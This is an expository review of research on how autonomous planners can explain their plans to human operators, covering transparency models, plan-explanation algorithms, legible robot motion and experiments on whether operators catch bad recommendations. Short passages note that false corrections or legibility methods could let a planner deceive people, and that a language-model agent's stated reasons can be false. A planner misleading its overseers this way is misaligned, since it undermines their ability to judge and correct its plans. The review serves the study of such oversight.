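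Each visual feature should have only one meaning. Chen and colleagues use a larger icon for a faster arrival in one passage and for a better fit in another, and for a different robot they consider using smaller icons to show uncertainty. Each choice may work by itself, but if all three appeared on one screen, an operator would not know whether a small icon meant a slow arrival, a poor fit or uncertainty.

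Experimenters later tested simpler displays. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants got the information from text, the appearance of the vehicles on the map and a pie chart. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, where they showed it as text and a sliding bar.

### Showing how sure the planner is

A display can show a plan's chance of success as a percentage, but people often misread percentages, especially near zero or 100. Chen and colleagues give the example of a probability that rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The change looks slight, but in odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1, which looks fivefold.

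They recommend considering ranges to show uncertainty, and graphics when the operator needs to compare how uncertain several things are. A wide band around the boat's projected path, for example, would show that the planner cannot predict the path precisely. They acknowledge that the evidence on the best format is unclear. Some researchers found that people reason better with frequencies, such as 19 missions in 20, while others found that the same errors persisted with frequencies.

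They advise military designers to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. This advice deserves more caution, because it would make an operator more inclined to choose a slower, safer boat over a fast drone that might run out of fuel, even though the drone would sometimes be the better choice. Showing both figures would take little space and would reduce the influence of the designer's framing.

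### Comparing two plans side by side

A planner's second choice is useful only if the operator can see what they would gain and lose by taking it. A military mission seldom has a single best plan, because a route that saves fuel may pass closer to the enemy. Perelman and colleagues note that, in an earlier study of route planning, groups of people and automated planners generally settled on two to six types of solution. Each could be reasonable, depending on how someone weighed the trade-offs.

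In 2015 Behymer and colleagues designed a plot that gives each factor, such as time or fuel, its own column. They put every factor on a scale from 0 to 100, ordered the columns by priority and marked each plan's score in each column. Participants compared plans on particular factors faster with this plot than with a chart or matrix. Stowers and colleagues adapted the plot for their base-defence experiment by adding the weight the planner gave each factor, the projected success of each plan and whether that projection rested on certain or uncertain information.

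For the vessel, the drone would score well on time and badly on fuel, and the reverse would be true of the boat. If the display also showed that fuel had the greatest weight and that the fuel estimate was uncertain, the operator would know that the ranking depended on one doubtful figure, which the operator couldn't tell from either fact alone.

Perelman and colleagues built a similar plot, the Comparator Display, for choosing routes. The planner divides the map into squares and gives each one a cost for every criterion, such as exposure to signal jamming. A route's total cost on a criterion, $x$, is the sum over the squares it crosses. The display places each route at the height

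$$f(x) = \left(2 - \frac{x}{\min(x)}\right) + \left|\min\left(2 - \frac{x}{\min(x)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\min$ means the lowest value among the routes on that criterion. A higher position is better. The second term is the same for every route in a column, so it moves them all up together. The gap between two routes is therefore their difference in cost divided by the cost of the cheapest route.

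Suppose the boat can take a north or a south channel. The routes use 10 and 12 units of fuel, so the gap in the fuel column is 0.2. Their exposures to jamming are 2 and 6 units, so the gap in that column is 2. The operator can see that the channels differ little in fuel but a great deal in exposure.

However, the plot shows relative differences, so the gap looks the same whether the exposures are dangerous or trivial. The formula also fails if the lowest route cost is zero. A further column combines the criteria into an overall score, and an operator in a hurry may read only that column and learn little more than they would from the planner's original ranking.

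Perelman and colleagues changed the scale after participants found an earlier version hard to understand. That version did help ten laboratory staff infer which threats a route avoided, but the staff saw only one route at a time, so the test provides little evidence about choosing between routes.

### What the machine knows about the operator

A display can describe a vehicle's plan completely and still leave the operator unsure who is responsible for what. In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) proposed a broader model that also covers the relationship between person and machine.

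Four of the six parts of Lyons's framework concern information about the robot and its surroundings. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose, the task model covers its current task, the analytical model covers how it makes decisions, and the environment model covers what it knows about conditions around it. In his example, a search-and-rescue drone hovers. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will expect this, but one who thinks it is returning to base will suspect a fault.

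Much of this overlaps with the SAT model, but Lyons includes more about the robot's general principles. He argues that if a robot can override a human instruction, the operator should know when and why it might do so. A display that explains only the current plan could leave this out until the robot refuses an instruction. Lyons suggests that training can teach operators about a robot's purpose and methods.

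The other two parts, the teamwork model and the human state model, cover the robot's information about the operator. The robot should show which tasks it treats as its own, which it treats as the operator's, and how much autonomy it currently has. It should also show what it has inferred about the operator's workload, emotions and physical condition. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this part of the model as information passing from the human to the automation, but Lyons also wants the robot to report its interpretation of that information back to the operator.

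Suppose the planner at the base detects slow responses from the operator, infers that they are overloaded and begins approving minor route changes itself. A display could describe every new route accurately at all three SAT levels without showing this change in authority. If the operator was on the phone to the harbour master, they can correct the planner's mistaken inference only if they can see it. A system that reported such inferences would need to measure the operator's condition well enough to be useful, and its reports would give a busy person more to read.

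### Observability, predictability and directability

Van de Merwe and colleagues also list the coactive design model as a transparency model. It has three requirements for people and machines that depend on each other. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

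SAT deals mainly with observability, though its projections help with predictability. A planner can still be hard to predict when the display shows its current plan clearly. If small changes in the wind make it switch between the drone and the boat every 30 seconds, the display may be accurate each time, but the operator has no stable plan to work with. Fixing this would require changing the planner itself, for example by making it keep a plan until another is clearly better.

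The most important addition is directability. If a screen shows all three SAT levels clearly but offers only accept and reject buttons, an operator who notices the outdated forecast cannot correct it, and may have to reject the plan and make another by hand.

Chen and colleagues recognized this need in their 2014 report and recommended that operators be able to change a planner's assumptions and compare solutions in a "what if" mode. This recommendation is not part of the three levels, so a designer who used only those levels as a checklist would miss it.

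### The two-way version of SAT

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added the operator's side to the group's model. In this "dynamic" version, the operator and the machine both share their goals, reasoning and projections. This version also includes their roles and how they divide the work, which brings it closer to Lyons's model.

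In this version, the planner's goals, reasoning and projections affect one another. A new goal changes which constraints matter, and so changes the predicted outcome. If events don't match the prediction, the planner has to revise its reasoning or choose another goal. The operator can intervene at any of these points.

For example, the operator at the base could correct the planner's wind assumption by entering the current reading, without having to design a new mission. If the drone now has enough fuel to stay above its reserve, the −6 penalty in the earlier policy calculation disappears. The drone's score then rises from −1 to +5, and the drone replaces the boat as the planner's first choice.

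Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that this exchange could also prevent information overload, because operators could specify what they need. The experiments they review don't establish this, because most of the communication in them went from the machine to the person, and the researchers left tests of fuller two-way communication for later. Two-way communication also requires the planner to understand and use the operator's input, which is much harder than displaying a reason.

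### When studies put the same information at different levels

According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, an earlier review of transparency models found that experimenters had interpreted and built the SAT levels differently, and that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive. Such differences are easy to find even in the work of Chen's own group.

| Information | One placement | Another placement |
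|---|---|---|
| Age of the data behind a recommendation | Level 2, in a convoy experiment where the agent added "1 hour" to its reason for a new route | Level 3, in the IMPACT proposal's example of an old weather report |
| Main influence on the agent's reasoning | Level 1, in an experiment with a robot that carried supplies for soldiers | Level 2, by the model's definition |
| Past performance | Level 2, in the general design advice | Level 3, in the same advice |
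| Uncertainty | Part of level 3, in the first IMPACT experiment | A separate addition to level 3, in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues |

Results are difficult to compare by level because two teams can both report a test of "reasoning transparency" after showing operators different things. If one team finds that level 2 information helps operators and another finds that it doesn't, one may have given a clear reason for avoiding a road, while the other added an ambiguous time.

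The two-way version does not solve this problem because it keeps the same three categories and adds information to them. Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from projection, which is a partial improvement because it lets experimenters see whether a prediction and a warning about that prediction have different effects. In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues instead included studies regardless of which model the experimenters had used, and grouped the results by the operator's task, such as responding to proposals or supervising vehicles.

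Experimenters could make comparison easier by listing every item on the screen with its SAT level. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues did this with an annotated picture of the display in their study of the supply-carrying robot. The picture shows that "level 1" included the robot's understanding of what its human teammates were doing, which another designer might have left out or classified differently.

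## How a planner can compute the explanation an operator needs

A display that covered all three SAT levels could show dozens of facts about one plan, most of which the operator would already know. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to compute which few are worth mentioning. They argue that a sensible plan looks wrong when the operator and the planner have different models of the task. The planner explains the plan by correcting the operator's model until the plan makes sense in that model too, a process they call model reconciliation.

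### Finding the fact that explains the plan

A planning model lists the facts at the start, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. Let $M^R$ be the planner's model and $M^H$ the operator's understanding of it. The cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$ is $C(\pi, M)$, which is infinite if the plan would fail, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner picks a plan $\pi^*$ that is cheapest in $M^R$. The plan needs explaining if $C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$, because the operator can then see another plan that looks better.

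An explanation $E$ is a set of corrections, each of which must agree with the planner's model. If $M^H + E$ is the operator's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}.$$

The smallest set $E$ that meets this condition is a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose a supply convoy can reach a base in 40 minutes over a bridge or in 70 minutes around a valley, and the planner sends it around the valley. The planner's model differs from the operator's in three ways: the bridge is closed, the trucks must keep 20 per cent of their fuel in reserve instead of 10, and rain will add ten minutes to either route. The trucks have enough fuel for either route even with the larger reserve.

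| Corrections to the operator's model | Bridge road | Valley road | Is the valley road now the best plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | 70 min | No |
| Fuel reserve | 40 min | 70 min | No |
| Rain | 50 min | 80 min | No |
| Fuel reserve and rain | 50 min | 80 min | No |
| Bridge | Impossible | 70 min | Yes |
| All three | Impossible | 80 min | Yes |

The minimal explanation is therefore "the bridge is closed". The software finds it by applying sets of corrections to the operator's model, trying smaller sets first. It replans after applying each set and stops when the chosen plan is optimal in the corrected model.

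Listing all three differences would also satisfy the condition, but the operator would have to work out which one mattered. An operator who decided it was the rain would expect the convoy to use the bridge on the next dry day. The planner's search trace, a record of the partial plans it considered, would be worse. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation given only in terms of the planner's own model a "soliloquy", which may suit an engineer debugging the software but few other people. The trace might not even contain the answer, because a planner whose model has the bridge closed may never generate a plan that crosses it.

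An operator who hears only about the bridge will expect the convoy in 70 minutes, but it will take 80. This short explanation justifies the choice of road but doesn't correct the operator's forecast, so the display still has to show the arrival time.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the operator learns something new. The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and its "tuck" action does both. An operator who knows neither requirement will wonder why it tucks, and the minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the operator later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate "crouch" action, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever else the operator learns about the planner's model. For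 the Fetch, it has two corrections instead of one: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it.

These methods leave out more in some tasks than in others. In two of the three test domains, the models differed in ten ways, and the smallest complete explanations had one to three corrections. In the third, a logistics problem with five differences, they had four or five. Computing the explanations can also be slow. When the models differed in three ways, the search for a minimal explanation in block-stacking problems took 2 to 19 seconds on a 12-core machine. When they differed in ten, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours, which can be too long for an operator with a vessel nine minutes away.

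### Do people explain plans this way?

A year later, the group tested the method on people in a study with the same main title as the earlier paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). The study used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date.

In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on a teammate's map. Twelve were told only to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but they don't by default, at least when the maps differ little and nobody is in a hurry. Many participants also added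 written notes, and some compared the plan with a particular alternative that the teammate might have expected.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the plan correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The experiment had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it shows that people can understand map corrections, but not how much the corrections improved their judgement.

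### Choosing a plan the operator already expects

A planner can sometimes avoid explaining itself by doing what the operator expects. An explicable plan is one that works in the planner's model and is close to the cheapest in the operator's:

$$C(\pi, M^H) \approx C^*_{M^H}.$$

No such plan exists for the convoy when the bridge is closed. But suppose the bridge is open to one truck at a time, so that crossing it takes 90 minutes in total. The operator, who doesn't know this, would find the bridge road natural. A planner that chose it would add 20 minutes to the trip to avoid one sentence of explanation, and the operator would still be surprised when the convoy arrived 50 minutes late.

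The 2018 experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues illustrates the trade-off between plan cost and explanation length. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Compromise plans averaged a cost of 8.5 and one correction, while fully explicable plans averaged a cost of 16 and needed no corrections. These averages come from 124, 25 and 40 cases respectively, so they are only a rough guide, but tripling a plan's cost is a large increase for avoiding two or three corrections.

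Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when given an explicable plan, even though that plan was optimal on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. People often can't see which plan is best even when they have the right facts, although the theory assumes they can.

### Movement that reveals the goal

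Sometimes an operator's only information about a vehicle is how it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

The two depend on inferences in opposite directions, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express as probabilities. Let $\xi$ be a whole path, $G$ a goal, and $\xi_{S \to Q}$ the part of the path from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$. If observers expect the robot to keep some cost $C$ low, such as distance travelled, predictable motion has a high value of

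$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C[\xi]},$$

and legible motion soon gives the true goal a high value of

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\,P(G).$$

Imagine two piers 2 km apart, and a patrol boat that starts 4 km south of the point midway between them. It is heading for the east pier. If the cost is distance in kilometres and both piers are equally likely at first, their approximation reduces to comparing $e^{-d}$ for each pier, where $d$ is the distance left to it. On the straight route, after travelling 2 km north, the boat is 2.06 km from the east pier and 2.50 km from the west pier. The probability that it is going east is

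$$\frac{e^{-2.06}}{e^{-2.06} + e^{-2.50}} \approx 0.61.$$

If the boat swings out 1 km further east, it is still 2.06 km from the east pier but 3.20 km from the west one, and the probability rises to 0.76. The detour makes the whole trip about 11 per cent longer. The curved route is more legible but less predictable than the straight one.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people recruited online, who watched a moving dot, a robot or a human reach for one of two objects. Viewers of legible motion averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded fast, correct guesses about the goal, while viewers of direct motion averaged 5.73. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the type of motion accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

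Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility improved as the path bent further from the direct one and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, the most exaggerated path made viewers less confident than a moderate one did, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

Later work tested legible motion in shared tasks. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found signs that it made physical collaboration more fluent. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied the idea to robots that infer which goal a user is steering towards and then help. The robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, and this reduced users' effort by 47 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent with a physical robot. The proposed explanation is that users recognized a correct inference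 sooner and stopped steering. The reduction in effort doesn't establish that users would notice a wrong inference sooner.

What a robot's movement should reveal depends on who is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) distinguishes motion that shows a robot's destination from motion that shows which side it will pass on. Someone walking towards the robot in a hallway probably needs to know the passing side first.

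### When the planner does not know what the operator believes

All of these methods need a model of the observer, and the original version of model reconciliation assumes that the planner has one, written in the same formal language as the planner's own model. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments cast doubt on this assumption even for a reaching arm. Viewers did not find the robot's direct reach more predictable than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people what path they expected, each gave a different answer for a different reason. One person thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

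If the planner's estimate of the operator's model is wrong, its explanation can omit a fact the operator needs. For example, if the estimate includes the bridge closure but the operator doesn't know about it, the planner will not explain the detour. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 extension that produces one explanation to cover several possible user models. With this extension, the planner would mention the closure if any of those models lacked it, though it would sometimes tell people what they already know. Even with a perfect estimate, several explanations may be equally long, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

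Letting the operator ask questions is simpler, because the planner doesn't have to estimate what the operator believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks why the convoy isn't using the bridge, the planner tries to find a plan that does, and the operator can compare the result with the original. This only works if the operator is suspicious enough to ask.

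*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) used a language model to handle such exchanges and assigned 66 online participants to that version and 65 to another. The analysis included only people who had used the explanations at least once, so it can't show how often operators would ask for them. Unlike operators comparing real plans, participants also knew the best score they could reach, and the software notified them when they reached it.

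### When the planner is a language model

Testing whether an explanation is complete requires explicit facts and costs, and a way to find the lowest-cost plan. A language-model agent that routes the convoy may have none of these in a form that other software can read. It can still write "I avoided the bridge because it is closed", which looks like a minimal explanation. But no search has established that the closure determined the route, and an agent's account of its own reasons can be false.

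Part of the method can still be used as a test. Someone could tell the agent that the bridge is open, change nothing else, and see whether it picks a different road. They would have to do this several times, because such an agent can answer the same request differently. If the route never changes, the bridge was probably not the reason for it. A changed route shows that the bridge affects the choice, but not that the chosen route is the best one.

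Another option is to keep an explicit task model outside the language model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. If a user asks, for example, why the robot can't pour from a flask into a mug, the language model identifies the objects and the action, then checks them against the robot's database of known objects, its record of what is in the room and its list of currently possible actions. If the robot's software has no record that the arm is holding the flask, the search stops there and the system tells the user which condition is missing.

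The user's question shows what they expected, so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user. But the system answers questions about why an action is unavailable, and explaining why the valley road is better than another workable road would still require scoring and comparing plans.

### When the correction is false

A false correction can make a plan look optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's model, and they note that dropping this rule would allow the planner to deceive people. Researchers have also used the calculations behind legible behaviour to mislead hostile observers about a goal, according to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026).

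The rule prevents deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. Suppose engineers reopened the bridge this morning and the planner is still using yesterday's map. "The bridge is closed" is still the minimal explanation and meets the condition. If the operator had heard about the reopening, accepting the explanation would mean replacing a true belief with a false one.

That operator could object, but objecting doesn't help if the system ignores it. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) replaces the single list of corrections with an exchange of arguments. It proves that every completed exchange succeeds, meaning that the person's picture of the planner's knowledge now supports the planner's conclusion. In the worked example, the planner has no reply to the person's last argument, yet the update deletes that argument and the exchange counts as a success. This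 is reasonable if the aim is to understand why the planner chose the valley road, but an operator deciding whether to approve the route also needs to know that the planner could not answer the objection.

Besch and colleagues instead let the user correct the robot. If the robot reports that it can't do something because the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the software overwrites the robot's record. This helps when the user is right, but a mistaken user could just as easily corrupt a correct record. For a bridge that a convoy is about to cross, a recent photograph would therefore be better evidence than the robot's model or the user's.

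The 2018 rescue experiment can't show whether operators would catch a false correction. Participants believed that some of the robot's plans might be impossible to carry out and that they would lose 400 points for accepting one, but every plan they saw would have worked.

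## Do transparent displays help operators reject bad plans?

An experiment can show whether a display helps people reject bad plans only if some of the plans are bad. The experimenters also have to count separately how often operators accept good plans and how often they reject bad ones. Either count alone can mislead, because an operator who doesn't check the plans can score perfectly on the good ones by accepting everything, or on the bad ones by rejecting everything.

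### Scoring acceptances and rejections

Chen and colleagues suggest scoring these decisions with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well operators distinguish right plans from wrong ones and how readily they accept plans in general. Accepting a right plan is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a wrong plan is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection.

Let $H$ be the share of right plans that the operator accepts and $F$ the share of wrong plans that the operator accepts. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The two scores are

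$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the operator tells right plans from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the operator needs to accept a plan. A negative value means they lean towards accepting.

Suppose a planner proposes 64 plans, 40 right and 24 wrong, and three groups of operators judge them using different displays.

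| Display | Right plans accepted (of 40) | Wrong plans accepted (of 24) | All plans accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36 | 12 | 48 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| A | 36 | 6 | 42 | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| B | 38 | 16 | 54 | 1.21 | −1.04 |

Display A halves the number of bad plans that operators accept. Display B makes operators more likely to accept both good and bad plans, and slightly worse at telling them apart. An experimenter who measured only acceptance would rank B first and A last. A trust questionnaire could easily give the same ranking, which is one reason to remember that Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency.

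The percentage of correct decisions is a safer measure in this example, but it can mislead when the planner is usually right. Here, operators make the right choice 75 per cent of the time at baseline, 84 per cent with display A and 72 per cent with display B. If the planner were right 90 times in 100 and operators accepted right and wrong plans at the same rates as before, they would make 86 correct decisions at baseline and about 89 with display B, even though they would catch only about three of the ten bad plans with B, compared with five at baseline.

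Compared with the baseline, operators using B reject 4.5 fewer good plans per hundred and accept 1.7 more bad ones. B is still better unless accepting a bad plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. B might be acceptable for choosing which drone photographs a field, but probably not for choosing a runway.

### The base-defence experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reported one of the first experiments on the IMPACT interface. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The planner was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Someone who always followed it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

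Performance improved as transparency increased, and neither workload nor response time went up. Trust also rose, although the planner was wrong equally often at every level. Participants may have trusted it too little at low transparency or too much at high transparency, and trust scores cannot show which. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so an individual's false-alarm rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and any finding about bad plans has to come from averaging over many people.

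Stowers and colleagues used a similar task with three displays. The first showed the vehicles' locations and the planner's proposed routes. The second added the planner's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better with the more transparent displays, and their trust was better calibrated. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they responded more slowly, probably because they had more to read.

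The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes six experiments in which people responded to a planner's proposals. Three found that transparency led people to accept more right proposals and reject more wrong ones, and another found no effect on these decisions. The remaining two mainly measured other things, such as conflicts between aircraft. These results are the best evidence that a transparent display can work like display A, but they come from a handful of laboratory tasks, and later experiments with many more trials per person give less reason to think that transparency helps people reject bad plans.

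### More good plans accepted, just as many bad ones

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Weather and other conditions on a vehicle's path could change its scores. An automated planner recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75 per cent of the time.

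The less transparent display showed participants how the planner weighted the three factors. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the planner rated higher on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. If the planner had adjusted a vehicle's score for rain, for example, a rain symbol appeared above that vehicle's bar on a graph, with the number of points added or subtracted.

When the planner recommended the wrong vehicle, it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The more transparent display contained evidence of the mistake. For example, a participant could see rain across the vehicle's path on the map but no rain symbol on the graph, and conclude that the planner had missed it. The experimenters put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was right, so that participants couldn't succeed by rejecting every plan in which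 they spotted an error.

| Average result | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| $d'$ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| $c$ | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong plans. In a block of 100 missions, participants accepted about four more of the 75 right plans with the more transparent display. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display.

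This result is easy to misread, because $d'$ rose and so participants did become better at telling right plans from wrong ones. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$z(F) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c.$$

For the less transparent display, the formula and the average scores give an estimate of about 26 per cent of wrong plans accepted. The more transparent display raised $d'$ to 2.15, which would have lowered the share to about 20 per cent if the criterion had not changed. But participants also became more willing to accept plans, so the estimate is about 25 per cent. These figures are approximate because the formula does not hold exactly for scores averaged over many people. They suggest that the more transparent display improved people's judgement, but that their greater willingness to accept plans cancelled most of the benefit for catching bad ones.

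In the practice trials, participants worked without the planner, chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the planner and the less transparent display, they were faster but no more accurate. The more transparent display raised accuracy to about 86 or 87 per cent. Practice could explain some of the improvement over the unaided trials, which came first, but it would not explain the difference between the two displays, because the experimenters varied their order.

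According to Tatasciore and colleagues, two earlier studies from their group found much the same pattern, with better sensitivity, a stronger bias towards agreeing, and gains that came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, similar to display B, in which greater transparency made people more biased towards the automation, worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

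Even the 73 per cent may overstate how well operators would handle a bad plan outside the study. The study had only two vehicles, so Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong, and nobody could replace one bad plan with another. The operator at the base, however, might reject the patrol boat for a good reason and then send a drone that runs out of fuel.

### Labels that show the planner's confidence

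A planner that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong could warn the operator, who might then read the explanation more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 67 of their participants by labelling each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants learned during training that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of the recommendation being right, and the labels were accurate.

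The labels did affect decisions. When the planner's confidence was labelled high, participants accepted 91 per cent of right plans and rejected 64 per cent of wrong ones. When it was labelled moderate, they accepted 87 per cent of right plans and rejected 74 per cent of wrong ones. Their ability to tell right plans from wrong ones did not differ significantly between the two kinds of mission, and the group with labels did no better overall than the group without them.

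It was sensible for people to rely more on high-confidence recommendations, which were wrong one time in ten, compared with four times in ten for low-confidence ones. The confidence label changed how readily people agreed but didn't make them better at finding mistakes. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would make the explanation more useful by drawing attention to it, but they found no evidence that it did.

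Professional pilots reacted similarly to confidence information in a study of in-flight icing by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots who saw the automation's current confidence were less prone to over-reliance than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of the pilots who saw its current confidence disagreed with any low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

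### When operators expect few errors

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants did a similar vehicle-selection task with a planner that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. Both displays showed the planner's final scores for each vehicle, and the more transparent one also showed how the planner had calculated them.

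Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the planner's information was accurate. Accepting a correct plan counted as a hit only if they also judged the information correctly. This test is stricter than most because participants got no credit for agreeing with a good recommendation by luck.

Greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate overall. It also stopped people from rejecting more good advice when the planner was less reliable. But it did not reduce their tendency to accept wrong advice when the planner was more reliable. Tatasciore and colleagues add that the more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable planner.

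So the explanation helped people catch bad plans when they had reason to expect them. Gegoff and colleagues think that participants with the reliable planner checked it less, which would be a sensible way to save effort when nine recommendations in ten are sound. If those participants didn't read the explanation, it couldn't help them. This result comes close to directly demonstrating the automation conundrum, and it means that the operators who most need help noticing a rare failure may benefit least from a transparent display.

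The finding about the reliable planner rests on few cases. Each participant completed 120 missions, so a planner that was 90 per cent reliable gave inaccurate information in only about 12 of them, and its recommended plan may still have been right in some of those. With so few bad plans per person, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Yet 10 per cent is a high failure rate for a system in service. If a planner failed in one mission in a thousand, its operators would have even less reason to study its calculations.

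### Airline pilots and NASA's landing planners

Most of these participants were students, who had no experience of the job and nothing at stake except course credit or a small payment. NASA's experiments with airline pilots partly address this problem. Its Emergency Landing Planner recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its destination safely. In an earlier simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who chose the poorer options tended to crash. The researchers suspected pilots might choose differently if they could see the risk.

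Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, gave 12 commercial pilots three versions of the planner's output. The first listed facts such as runway length and weather. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. The third added reasons, such as too strong a crosswind on a runway.

In half the scenarios, pilots had information the planner lacked, such as a passenger's serious illness. The airport the planner ranked safest might then be the wrong choice because it had no hospital nearby. Pilots ranked the possible airports, and the researchers measured the correlation between their ranking and the planner's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

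| Scenario | Facts only | With estimate | With estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner have the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knows something the planner does not | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

A good display should raise agreement in the first row and leave it low in the second. The estimate alone appears to do this, but when the reasons were added, pilots also agreed more with a planner that was missing an important fact. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too convincing.

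The evidence for this is weak. The increase in the second row was not statistically significant, and differences between the scenarios could have caused it. The researchers also pooled all the pilots' answers into one ranking and compared each pilot's ranking with it. When pilots had extra information, agreement with the pooled ranking fell from 0.72 with facts only to 0.48 with reasons, but the pooled ranking came from the same 12 pilots, so it is not an independent standard of what was right.

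Still, the result shows why preferences are a poor guide. All 12 pilots preferred the display with reasons, and they trusted the planner significantly more with it than with the facts alone. But they may also have deferred to the planner when they should not have while using that display.

In such cases, an explanation of the planner's reasoning can be true, relevant and well supported but still incomplete. For example, "the crosswind is within limits" does not mention the sick passenger. The pilot has to notice the omission, which is harder than noticing that a stated reason is false. The missing rain symbol in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues posed a similar difficulty.

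### Less checking with more explanation

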